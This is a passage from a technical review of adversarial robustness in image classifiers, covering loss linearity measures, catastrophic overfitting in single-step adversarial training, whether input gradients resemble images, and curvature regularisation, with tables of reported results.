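| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A loss of 10 means the correct class has a probability of about 0.00005, so an error of this size can hide a very confident misclassification. Adversarial training makes the loss close to linear only when the training attack is strong enough. Increasing the number of steps from 4 to 16 raised robust accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points.

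The number of steps required varies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, successfully trained a ResNet-18 at the same radius with two PGD steps, each half the radius long. Qin and colleagues list a step size of 0.1, more than three times the radius, for their other CIFAR-10 networks. If they also used it here, each step could cross the entire box, and two such steps may be little better than one. Smaller steps don't fully solve the problem, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step training also failed at larger radii.

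### Sampling the error at random points

Searching for the worst case takes many gradient computations per image. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, use a cheaper measure that needs only three loss values. They pick two random points a and b within the radius, and a random point on the line between them, and calculate

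| L((1 − α)a + αb) − (1 − α)L(a) − αL(b) |

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. The error is the average over many such choices. In the quadratic example, with a = −0.1, b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the loss at the midpoint is 0.2 and the average of the two ends is 0.4, so the gap is again 0.2.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the square of this gap for their three Swin Transformers on 10,000 ImageNet validation images at a radius of 4/255. The typical gap in the table is calculated from their average logarithms, so extreme images have less influence on it.

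| Quantity | Standard | Gradient penalty | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared gap | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average log₁₀ of the squared gap | −4.57 | −6.60 | −6.84 |
| Typical gap | 0.0052 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

Both robust networks have squared gaps about two orders of magnitude smaller than the standard network's. Squaring exaggerates the difference, because adversarial training shrinks the typical gap only about 14-fold. Unlike normalised curvature at the clean image, the squared gap also distinguishes the two robust networks. The adversarially trained network's average squared gap is less than half that of the network with the gradient penalty, a difference of about six times the statistical uncertainty.

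A small sampled error is weak evidence of robustness on its own. The standard network's typical error is only 0.005, yet AutoAttack fools it on almost every image. Random points mostly miss the few directions in which the loss bends. Suppose a quadratic loss over 3,072 colour values bends in only one direction, to which every value contributes equally. The average sampled error is then about 28,000 times smaller than the worst-case error within the same box. The sampled error is therefore more useful for comparing networks, or one network at different times, than for judging whether an attack could succeed.

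### Comparing gradients at nearby points

Andriushchenko and Flammarion use gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the input gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the radius:

alignment = E [ cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

The alignment of two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are nearly perpendicular. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (5, 0) have an alignment of 0.95.

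Alignment ignores the length of the gradient, so a robust network doesn't score higher merely because its gradients are small. Alignment can also be high when the loss is curved. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient always lies along the weights, so alignment is 1 however strongly softmax curves the loss. This insensitivity makes alignment suitable for studying FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. If those signs were constant throughout the box, FGSM would find the worst perturbation even if the loss were nonlinear.

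### The gap between one step and many

One test of linearity that takes little compute is to compare accuracy under FGSM with accuracy under many-step PGD. The difference is small when the loss is close to linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran both attacks, along with DeepFool and a shorter PGD, on their CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy before adversarial fine-tuning | Accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
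|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning shrank the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. The fine-tuned network is much harder to fool, but when it can be fooled, one step is usually enough.

A large gap means the loss is strongly nonlinear, but a small gap doesn't prove that the network is robust. Both attacks follow gradients, so they can fail when gradients are nearly zero or point the wrong way. Even ordinary adversarial training may leave some gradient masking. A WideResNet-28-8 that Qin and colleagues trained this way kept 56.76% accuracy under a simple 20-step attack but only 48.79% under an attack that targets each class separately. They suggest masking as a possible reason for the difference. Even without masking, though, targeting each class separately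 might find peaks of the loss that a single search misses.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran further checks on their gradient-penalty network. Its accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the attack radius grew, and doubling the iterations of most of AutoAttack's components raised the success rate by only 0.02%. They also tested it on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 63.59% on these, compared with 54% on examples made directly on it with the same attack. If the examples from the other network had lowered its accuracy more, its own gradients would probably have been misleading the attack.

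### How single-step training collapses

FGSM training needs only one gradient per image to build each adversarial example, so it takes far less computation than PGD training. But the network can lose all its robustness to PGD within one epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the training attack, and the failure appears on both training and test images.

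The collapse produces gradient masking in the following way:

1. Early in training, the gradient barely changes within the radius. FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation, and training on it makes the network more robust.
2. The weights then change so that the loss is low at the point FGSM reaches but high elsewhere within the radius.
3. FGSM examples become easy to classify, so training on them no longer corrects the errors at other points.
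4. Clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM rise, while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded these changes in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

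They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. A tiny change to the image could then switch many ReLU units on or off, which changed the direction of the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. A single filter can destroy local linearity in a small network, but they could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

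In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined the distorted loss by testing a collapsed network with FGSM at many step sizes, including negative ones, which move against the gradient. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one, so an increase like this is a clear sign that the attack is failing. They call the pattern epsilon overfitting because the network does well only at certain perturbation sizes.

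### When the collapse happens

Larger perturbations and longer training both make the collapse more likely. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the term "delayed catastrophic overfitting" for methods that are stable at one radius or training length but fail at a larger one. One example is N-FGSM, which adds random noise to the image before the FGSM step. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with N-FGSM for 200 epochs had 41.86% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255 and 0.00% at 26/255. Starting from a pretrained network helps, but training can still collapse at larger radii. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, FGSM fine-tuning collapsed at 16/255 and ended 10.0% less robust than PGD fine-tuning.

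Whether training collapses also depends on the images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) split the training set by input gradient size. At a radius of 12/255 with large steps, training collapsed on the images with large gradients but not on those with small ones. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) induced the collapse by modifying the dataset, so the training attack is not the only cause.

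The problem also occurs with other attacks and on larger images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure when training uses a single step of DeepFool. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw it in a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, even though they added a random start to FGSM. The network began to collapse around epoch 43, and by epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

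### Detecting it during training

Wong and colleagues recommend running five-step PGD on a single batch at the end of each epoch and stopping training if accuracy under this attack suddenly drops. This check takes little compute, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that stopping early often results in much lower clean accuracy.

The check also fails if the attack is too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked FGSM training batch by batch and found that accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. With steps of 2/255, the three-step attack could move a colour value by only 6/255, less than the full radius of 8/255. This may partly explain why it failed, in addition to the misleading gradients.

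Measures of linearity can signal false robustness without a successful attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that their sampled error rose sharply when accuracy under PGD fell. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020), instead tracked the length of the perturbations from a Frank–Wolfe attack. This attack averages the corners of the box that successive gradients point to. When the gradient keeps changing direction, the corners partly cancel and the perturbation gets shorter. Two steps were enough to reveal the collapse in robustness, even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

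Teymourian and colleagues avoid even this extra computation with PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient used to build the adversarial example and the gradient at that example. The second gradient takes almost no computation beyond the ordinary weight update. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

### Preventing it, and the dispute over why that works

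Wong and colleagues found that a random start within the radius helped FGSM training, and suggested that it did so by making the adversarial examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD example to a corner of the box, where FGSM examples lie. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so PGD training does not need examples from inside the box.

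They attribute the benefit of a random start to a shorter average perturbation, since linear approximations are more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

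Perturbation length alone does not easily explain why N-FGSM stays stable at larger radii than FGSM. N-FGSM uses noise of up to twice the radius and does not clip the result back to the box, so its perturbations are generally longer than those of FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues argue that varying the size of the perturbation matters because it stops the network from fitting one particular step. The experiment with PGD corners does not rule this out, since PGD still chooses each corner by following several gradients, and variety may matter only when the attack takes a single step.

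Training can also penalise nonlinearity directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalises low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower because each weight update has to differentiate the input gradient. Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalise their sampled error instead, which needs no such derivative. A CIFAR-10 run took 6.29 minutes with their penalty, 15.89 with GradAlign and 5.06 with FGSM alone. Their adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only when the error is unusually high.

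| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.95% | 24.77% |

Preventing the collapse therefore doesn't make one step as good as ten, and the difference grows with the radius.

The success of these penalties shows that preserving local linearity can prevent the collapse. Experiments on a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent it but is not necessary. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to how strongly the gradient is concentrated in a few colour values, and changes the shape of the FGSM step accordingly. Together with random noise and a smoothness penalty, the modified step reached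 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same recipe with the usual FGSM step collapsed on one of three seeds, so a single successful run can be misleading.

### Why training does not recover

FGSM stops working because the loss is no longer locally linear, but this doesn't explain why training fails to return to the robust solution it had an epoch earlier. To investigate this, Pan saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction had already been falling for 200 to 300 batches, a warning that measuring once per epoch would miss.

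Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the network using these averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust solution. This adds to the local linearity explanation, because the collapsed network still has misleading gradients.

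The proposed remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Pan combined it with a training method that keeps the logits for clean and adversarial images close together. On CIFAR-10, the combination never collapsed and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the training method alone collapsed in half of its runs. Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

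Another explanation, from *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), is that the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. This fits the finding that a collapsed network can classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images. The perturbation depends on the correct label, so the network can learn to read the label from it.

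## Measuring whether input gradients look like the image

The measurements so far use the size of the input gradient and how its direction changes from point to point. They don't use its pattern across the pixels, which usually resembles the input image in adversarially trained networks.

### What the pictures contain

Researchers plot two different gradients. The loss gradient gives the effect of each colour value on the loss. The class-score gradient gives its effect on a single logit, usually that of the correct or predicted class. The two are related by

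∇ₓL = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇ₓf_k

where y_k is again 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss gradient is one tenth of the difference between the two class-score gradients. It contains only what separates the two classes, whereas a class-score gradient also contains anything that raises both logits together.

A class-score gradient that resembles the image doesn't prove that a network is robust, because predictions depend only on differences between logits. Suppose we add c‖x‖²/2 to every logit, where c is a constant. Softmax cancels the addition, so the probabilities, the loss gradient and the robustness stay the same. But every class-score gradient gains the term c·x, which is the image multiplied by c, so for large c the gradient looks like the image.

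Some papers use "saliency map" to mean the class-score gradient, and others use it to mean the gradient's largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. The second version discards the sign, so a gradient that flips between positive and negative from pixel to pixel can produce the same map as a smooth one.

Gradients also need rescaling before they can be displayed. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, clipped their colour-image gradients to within three standard deviations of the mean, then stretched the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a gradient has one value of 100 and 3,071 values of 1 or −1, the smaller values take up only 2% of the brightness scale without clipping, and the picture looks blank. Clipping raises their share to about 16%, which makes their pattern visible.

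Scaling each picture separately hides the size of the gradient. The standard ImageNet transformer described earlier has gradients about 90 times as long as those of its adversarially trained counterpart, but the scaled pictures can have similar contrast. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore print the gradient's norm in the corner of each picture.

### The first reports

Tsipras and colleagues were the first to report that loss gradients in adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the image, while those in standard networks looked like noise. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs and birds. They judged the gradients by eye and called the experiments exploratory. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already reported clearer gradients in networks trained with a gradient penalty.

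Tsipras and colleagues also used PGD to follow the gradient much farther than in training. On CIFAR-10 they allowed l2 perturbations of length 4.7, 15 times the training radius of 0.314. PGD often turned the image into a plausible member of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but produced a noisy version of the original when the network was standard. The recognisable images are also some evidence against gradient masking, since misleading gradients would be unlikely to produce them.

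Adversarially trained networks may have input gradients that look like the image because they have learned to ignore tiny pixel changes. These changes do not affect human vision, so a network that ignores them should rely more on what people see. If so, classifiers made robust by other methods should have similar gradients.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this prediction with randomized smoothing, which needs no adversarial training. A smoothed classifier averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of the image:

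f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ]

Each entry of η is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average can change only slowly as x changes, which guarantees that the prediction stays the same within some l2 radius.

They ran 300 steps of PGD on a smoothed ImageNet ResNet-50 at an l2 radius of 40. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is equivalent to changing every colour value by about a tenth of its range. The resulting images resembled the target classes, but their overall structure was often wrong. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. At high noise levels PGD tended to produce a single object, and at low levels it scattered parts of the object across the image.

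The comparison was again by eye, and the PGD steps for the standard network were four times as long as those for the robust ones. Following the gradient of the target class's logit gave more convincing pictures than following the gradient of the loss. Picture quality also didn't track robustness closely. Adding adversarial training to a smoothed network greatly raises its certified accuracy, but Kaur and colleagues saw little difference in the pictures.

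Part of the effect may come from averaging, which cancels noise that differs between copies of the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that "perceptually-aligned gradients" can mean that a single gradient highlights relevant features, that following many gradients generates recognisable images, or that gradients averaged over noisy copies look sharper. The experiments with smoothed networks mostly concern image generation, so they are weaker evidence about what a single gradient looks like.

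### Correlation with edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced visual judgement with a number. For each image, their procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel with Sobel filters, and add the squares of the two rates. The sum is the edge energy.
2. At each pixel, take the largest absolute value of the class-score gradient among the three colour channels.
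3. Take the logarithm of both quantities and calculate their correlation across the pixels.

Of the three Swin Transformers described earlier, the standard network had an average correlation of −0.45 over 10,000 ImageNet validation images, while the adversarially trained network and the one with a gradient penalty both had +0.56. Using the loss gradient instead gave −0.44 and +0.57. The standard deviation between images was only about 0.15, so the difference does not depend on a few unusual images.

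The negative correlation is surprising because pure noise would give a value near zero. The standard network's gradients therefore have a pattern, and they tend to be largest in flat regions of the image and smallest along edges.

A correlation of 0.56 means edge energy accounts for about a third of the variation in log saliency. The measure captures where the large gradients lie, but it ignores their signs and does not distinguish the object's edges from the background's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think it understates the relationship for that reason. Taking logarithms also gives tiny values a lot of influence, since a change from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.1.

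The edge correlation also doesn't capture differences in colour. The adversarially trained network's gradients have many more values extremely close to zero than those of the network with the gradient penalty, almost all of them in the green channel. The correlation is 0.5627 for both networks, even though their accuracies under AutoAttack differ by 4.6 percentage points, so it doesn't track robustness among robust networks either.

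### Boundary distance as an explanation

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, derive the resemblance from boundary distance. Take a two-class linear classifier with score w·x and no offset. Its gradient is w, so the earlier formula for the boundary distance becomes

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For a given image, moving the boundary farther away is the same thing as making the gradient point more nearly along the image. They call this quantity the alignment, and define it for deep networks by replacing w with the class-score gradient.

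The relation is exact for this classifier, but the resemblance it predicts is very weak. A CIFAR-10 image whose colour values are all around 0.5 has a length of about 28. With the median distances estimated earlier, 0.11 for the standard model and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one, the cosine would rise from 0.004 to 0.03. The latter is close to the 0.02 typical of two random directions. The gradient would still be almost perpendicular to the image, so the sketch that people see must come from something other than this overall alignment. Shifting the pixel scale, for example by subtracting the mean colour, also changes the cosine, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge.

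Bias terms further weaken the relation between alignment and boundary distance. In a ReLU network, each logit equals x·∇ₓf plus a term from the biases, and that term can increase the boundary distance without changing the alignment.

Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained with gradient penalties of different strengths rather than on adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, the median alignment over 1,000 images rose steadily with the median boundary distance. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and distance were highly correlated on MNIST but had no visible correlation on ImageNet, so the theory describes the ImageNet networks only on average.

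In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), Wang, Fredrikson and Datta offer a related explanation. They argue that a robust network's gradient at the image is nearly perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary. A standard ReLU network's gradient can change between the image and the boundary, so its gradient at the image may not be perpendicular to any nearby boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradients at the image and at the nearest boundary point differ by at most λ times the distance to the boundary.

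One way to compare the class-score gradients at an image and at the closest adversarial example found is to measure the length of their difference. On ImageNet, this length was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for a network adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 3. But the gradients do not have unit length, and robust networks have smaller gradients, which alone could explain the whole drop even if the directions were no closer. For example, the difference between two perpendicular vectors has length 8.49 if each vector has length 6, and 0.41 if each has length 0.29. The cosine similarity between the two gradients would show whether their directions became closer.

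Even if the input gradient matched the perpendicular to the decision boundary exactly, that would not explain why the perpendicular should look like the object. Wang and colleagues correlated how close the gradient is to the perpendicular with four measures of how well the gradient picks out the object. The correlations were 0.40, 0.46, −0.19 and 0.07, so closeness to the perpendicular is at best a partial explanation.

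### Robustness off the data manifold

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju assume that photographs lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The tangent space at each image contains the directions along the surface. On-manifold changes follow these directions and produce other plausible images, while off-manifold changes are perpendicular to them and look like noise.

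If P is the projection onto the tangent space, the off-manifold share of a gradient is

‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

They prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the average squared change in the output from the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the average squared change from all of the noise. For example, suppose the manifold is the horizontal axis of a plane and the gradient is (3, 1). The off-manifold share is 1/10. Noise with variance σ² in each direction produces an average squared change of 10σ² in the output, and the vertical part of the noise accounts for σ² of that.

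Having a gradient along the manifold is thus equivalent to being insensitive to off-manifold noise. The theorem does not explain why robust training should produce this property, but Srinivas and colleagues offer two arguments for why it should.

The first argument concerns a gradient penalty, which penalises slopes in every direction equally. Reducing slopes along the manifold lowers accuracy, because the network needs them to tell the classes apart. Off-manifold slopes are not needed to classify photographs, so training can remove them without lowering accuracy. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

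The second argument uses linear regression with weight decay, whose learned weights are a weighted sum of the training images. A perturbation perpendicular to every training image therefore doesn't change the model's output. This helps only if such directions exist, and CIFAR-10 almost certainly has none, because its 50,000 training images are enough to span all 3,072 input dimensions.

A test of this idea on CIFAR-10 used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each image to 128 numbers and reconstruct it, to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. ResNet-18 networks were then tested with random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal size. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to the off-manifold perturbations. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant.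 Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply at the same point. Different kinds of robust training gave the same pattern.

This supports the first argument but doesn't show that the gradients lie mostly on the manifold. Because there are 2,944 off-manifold dimensions and only 128 on-manifold ones, a network equally sensitive to both kinds of perturbation would still have 96% of its gradient's squared length off the manifold. For that share to fall to half, on-manifold perturbations would have to change the output about 4.8 times as much as off-manifold ones. The result also depends on the autoencoder, because any real detail that 128 numbers cannot capture counts as off-manifold.

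The same study measured how much gradients look like images by comparing them with the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable according to a diffusion model (a generator trained to remove noise). It made the comparison with LPIPS, which measures perceptual similarity using the activations of another image network. Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell, so more robustness does not always make gradients look more like images. The networks at the peak were still accurate.

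On CIFAR-10, the main comparison used the sum of the class-score gradients. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this sum can change without affecting predictions. Srinivas and colleagues repeated the test using only the gradient of the predicted class's score and a class-conditional diffusion model, and found the same pattern. Gradients of logit differences would be a stricter test.

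Their theory also predicts that gradients should highlight only the informative part of the image, which they call the signal. For the best possible classifier, given complete knowledge of the data,

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes equally to both terms on the right and cancels. They checked this on MNIST images with a letter "A" placed above or below the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This is good evidence, but the background was very simple. In real photographs the background often helps predict the class, and then there may be no part of the image to ignore.

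Insensitivity to off-manifold noise does not guarantee adversarial robustness either. Tsipras and colleagues construct an artificial dataset on which the most accurate classifier is not robust.

### Training for aligned gradients

If aligned gradients contribute to robustness, training a network to have them should make it more robust. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that using saliency maps to imitate adversarial perturbations during training improved robustness on small datasets, and that finer maps improved it more. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have aligned gradients. The networks became significantly more robust, especially when alignment was better, and the method also improved existing forms of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the benefit as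 small on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

They tried a simpler target on the full ImageNet dataset. For each image, they chose a class at random, favouring those with high predicted probabilities, and rewarded a high cosine similarity between that class's gradient and the image's edge energy. The reward does not depend on the size of the gradient. They did not train the network on adversarial examples. AutoAttack accuracies in the table are for a radius of 4/255.

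| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Edge correlation, class score | Edge correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge-aligned | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 | +0.57 |

The edge-aligned network achieves 62% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, with slightly lower clean accuracy. It has the highest class-score correlation in the table but the lowest robust accuracy of the three robust networks. Aligning gradients with edges therefore improves robustness, but not enough to match adversarial training.

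Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried two versions of edge matching that failed. In the first, they trained the absolute values of the class-score gradient to match edges. The values did match, but the network did not become robust, because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. In the second, they used the loss gradient, and its similarity to the edges was still zero after 27 epochs.

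They regard the successful version as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the target is the same for every class, so there is another possible explanation. A network can match the target by enlarging the part of the gradient that all the logits share, which softmax cancels, or by shrinking the parts that differ between classes. Shrinking those parts makes the loss gradient smaller, which could increase robustness whatever the target looked like. The lower correlation for the loss gradient, 0.39 compared with 0.61, is consistent with this explanation, since the loss gradient lacks the shared part. Repeating the training with a meaningless pattern in place of the edges would show how much of the 35.02% depends on resemblance to the image.

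## Testing whether the changed geometry produces the robustness

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, shrinks the input gradient, flattens the loss and makes the gradient resemble the image. These changes happen during the same training run, so comparing two finished networks can't show which of them makes a network hard to fool, and some may be by-products. Boundary distance can't be the cause because it is itself a measure of robustness. A network is robust on an image when the boundary lies beyond the attack radius.

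Researchers can learn more by imposing one property directly. For example, they can add a curvature penalty to the ordinary training loss, train the network without adversarial examples, and then attack it. If the network resists a strong attack, the property is a plausible cause of robustness. But imposing one property usually changes others too, and a network with misleading gradients can withstand a weak attack without being robust.

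### How gradient and curvature limit the distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first worked out how curvature should affect robustness in a simplified two-class case. The prediction changes when the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2 (about 0.69) for cross-entropy. Let c = t − L(x) be the gap between this threshold and the loss at the image x, let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, and suppose the earlier quadratic approximation is exact.

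The smallest perturbation r that reaches the threshold must satisfy g·r + ½ rᵀHr = c. The gradient term is at most ‖g‖‖r‖. The curvature term is at most ½ν‖r‖², where ν is the largest eigenvalue of H and is not negative. Therefore

½ν‖r‖² + ‖g‖‖r‖ ≥ c

and solving for ‖r‖ gives a lower bound on the distance:

‖r‖ ≥ 2c / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νc))

When ν is zero, this becomes c/‖g‖, the same form as the distance formula for a linear classifier. The table gives the bound for a loss gap of 1.

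| Gradient norm | Curvature 0 | Curvature 4 | Curvature 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0 | no limit | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Halving the gradient doubles the lower bound on the distance to the boundary if the loss is linear, but raises it by less than a fifth if the curvature is 4. At that curvature, the bound is only 0.71 even if the gradient is zero. Reducing curvature can't raise the bound above 1 if the gradient norm stays at 1.

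The bound is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction. Otherwise, the true distance can be larger, up to the result of the same formula with ‖g‖ replaced by the gradient's component along that direction. For a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature of 4, the average cosine of 0.43 in the standard ResNet-18 would put the distance between 0.50 and 0.61. The cosine of 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning would narrow the range to 0.50 to 0.52.

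This analysis holds only if the quadratic model is accurate. In the earlier logistic regression example, with a score of 1 and weights of length 1, the boundary is at a distance of 1 and the formula gives 1.03. Multiplying the scores by ten does not move the boundary, but the formula now gives 17. The loss around such a confident image is almost flat and bends upwards only farther out, so derivatives at the image do not reflect the bend. The bound helps explain how gradient and curvature combine, but it cannot be used to certify a real network.

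### Penalising curvature

To test the idea on real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed curvature regularisation, or CURE. It adds the following penalty to the training loss:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1. The penalty is small if the gradient barely changes over a step of length h in that direction. Penalising every direction would take far more computation and seems unnecessary, because only a few directions are strongly curved and the gradient tends to lie close to the most curved one.

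"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" applies CURE to pretrained CIFAR-10 networks for 20 epochs, with a step size of h = 1.5 for most of that time. The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255. On that scale, the step changes each colour value by about 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change would be 6.9/255, which is close to the attack radius. Anyone repeating the experiment should work out which scale applies, because the two versions penalise curvature over very different distances.

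The table gives results at a radius of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training under PGD come from Mądry and colleagues, so the training recipes do not match. The AutoAttack results come from Croce and Hein.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | – |
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | – |
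| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.6% | 0.0% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 44.0% |

AutoAttack lowered the CURE results by less than three percentage points, so most of the measured robustness is real. In an earlier check, a gradient-free attack called SPSA left the larger network with 44.5% accuracy, while 100 steps of PGD left it with 41.1%. If misleading gradients had been protecting the network, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

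CURE also gave the ResNet-18 a curvature profile very similar to that of the adversarially fine-tuned network, and robust accuracy rose during training as curvature fell. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a "driving effect" of adversarial training rather than a by-product. They suggest that the remaining gap in robustness comes either from effects a quadratic model leaves out or from poorly chosen settings.

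However, a network can also reduce the CURE penalty by making both gradients small. The experiment therefore supports curvature as the cause only if the gradient stayed about the same size. The paper does not report whether it did.

### Separating curvature from gradient size

Srinivas and colleagues trained networks with low curvature and left the gradient free. They prove that a network's normalised curvature cannot be large if each layer has low curvature and doesn't stretch its input much. Their design therefore limits how far each layer can stretch its input, and replaces ReLU with a centred softplus:

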